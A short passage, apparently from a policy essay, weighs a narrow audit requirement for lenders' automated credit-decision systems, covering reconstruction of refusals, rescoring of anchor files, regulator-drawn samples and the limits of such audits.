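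These objections are stronger against a general certificate of fairness than against a narrow requirement to reconstruct refusals and rescore anchors. Errors in both tasks are easy to define, and the auditor can repeat the work after each update. Limiting the requirement to large lenders would avoid most of the cost, and having the regulator draw the sample would stop lenders from choosing their best files. The law would still have to say how many changed decisions are too many, and a lender could pass the audit even if its judge predicted repayment badly.
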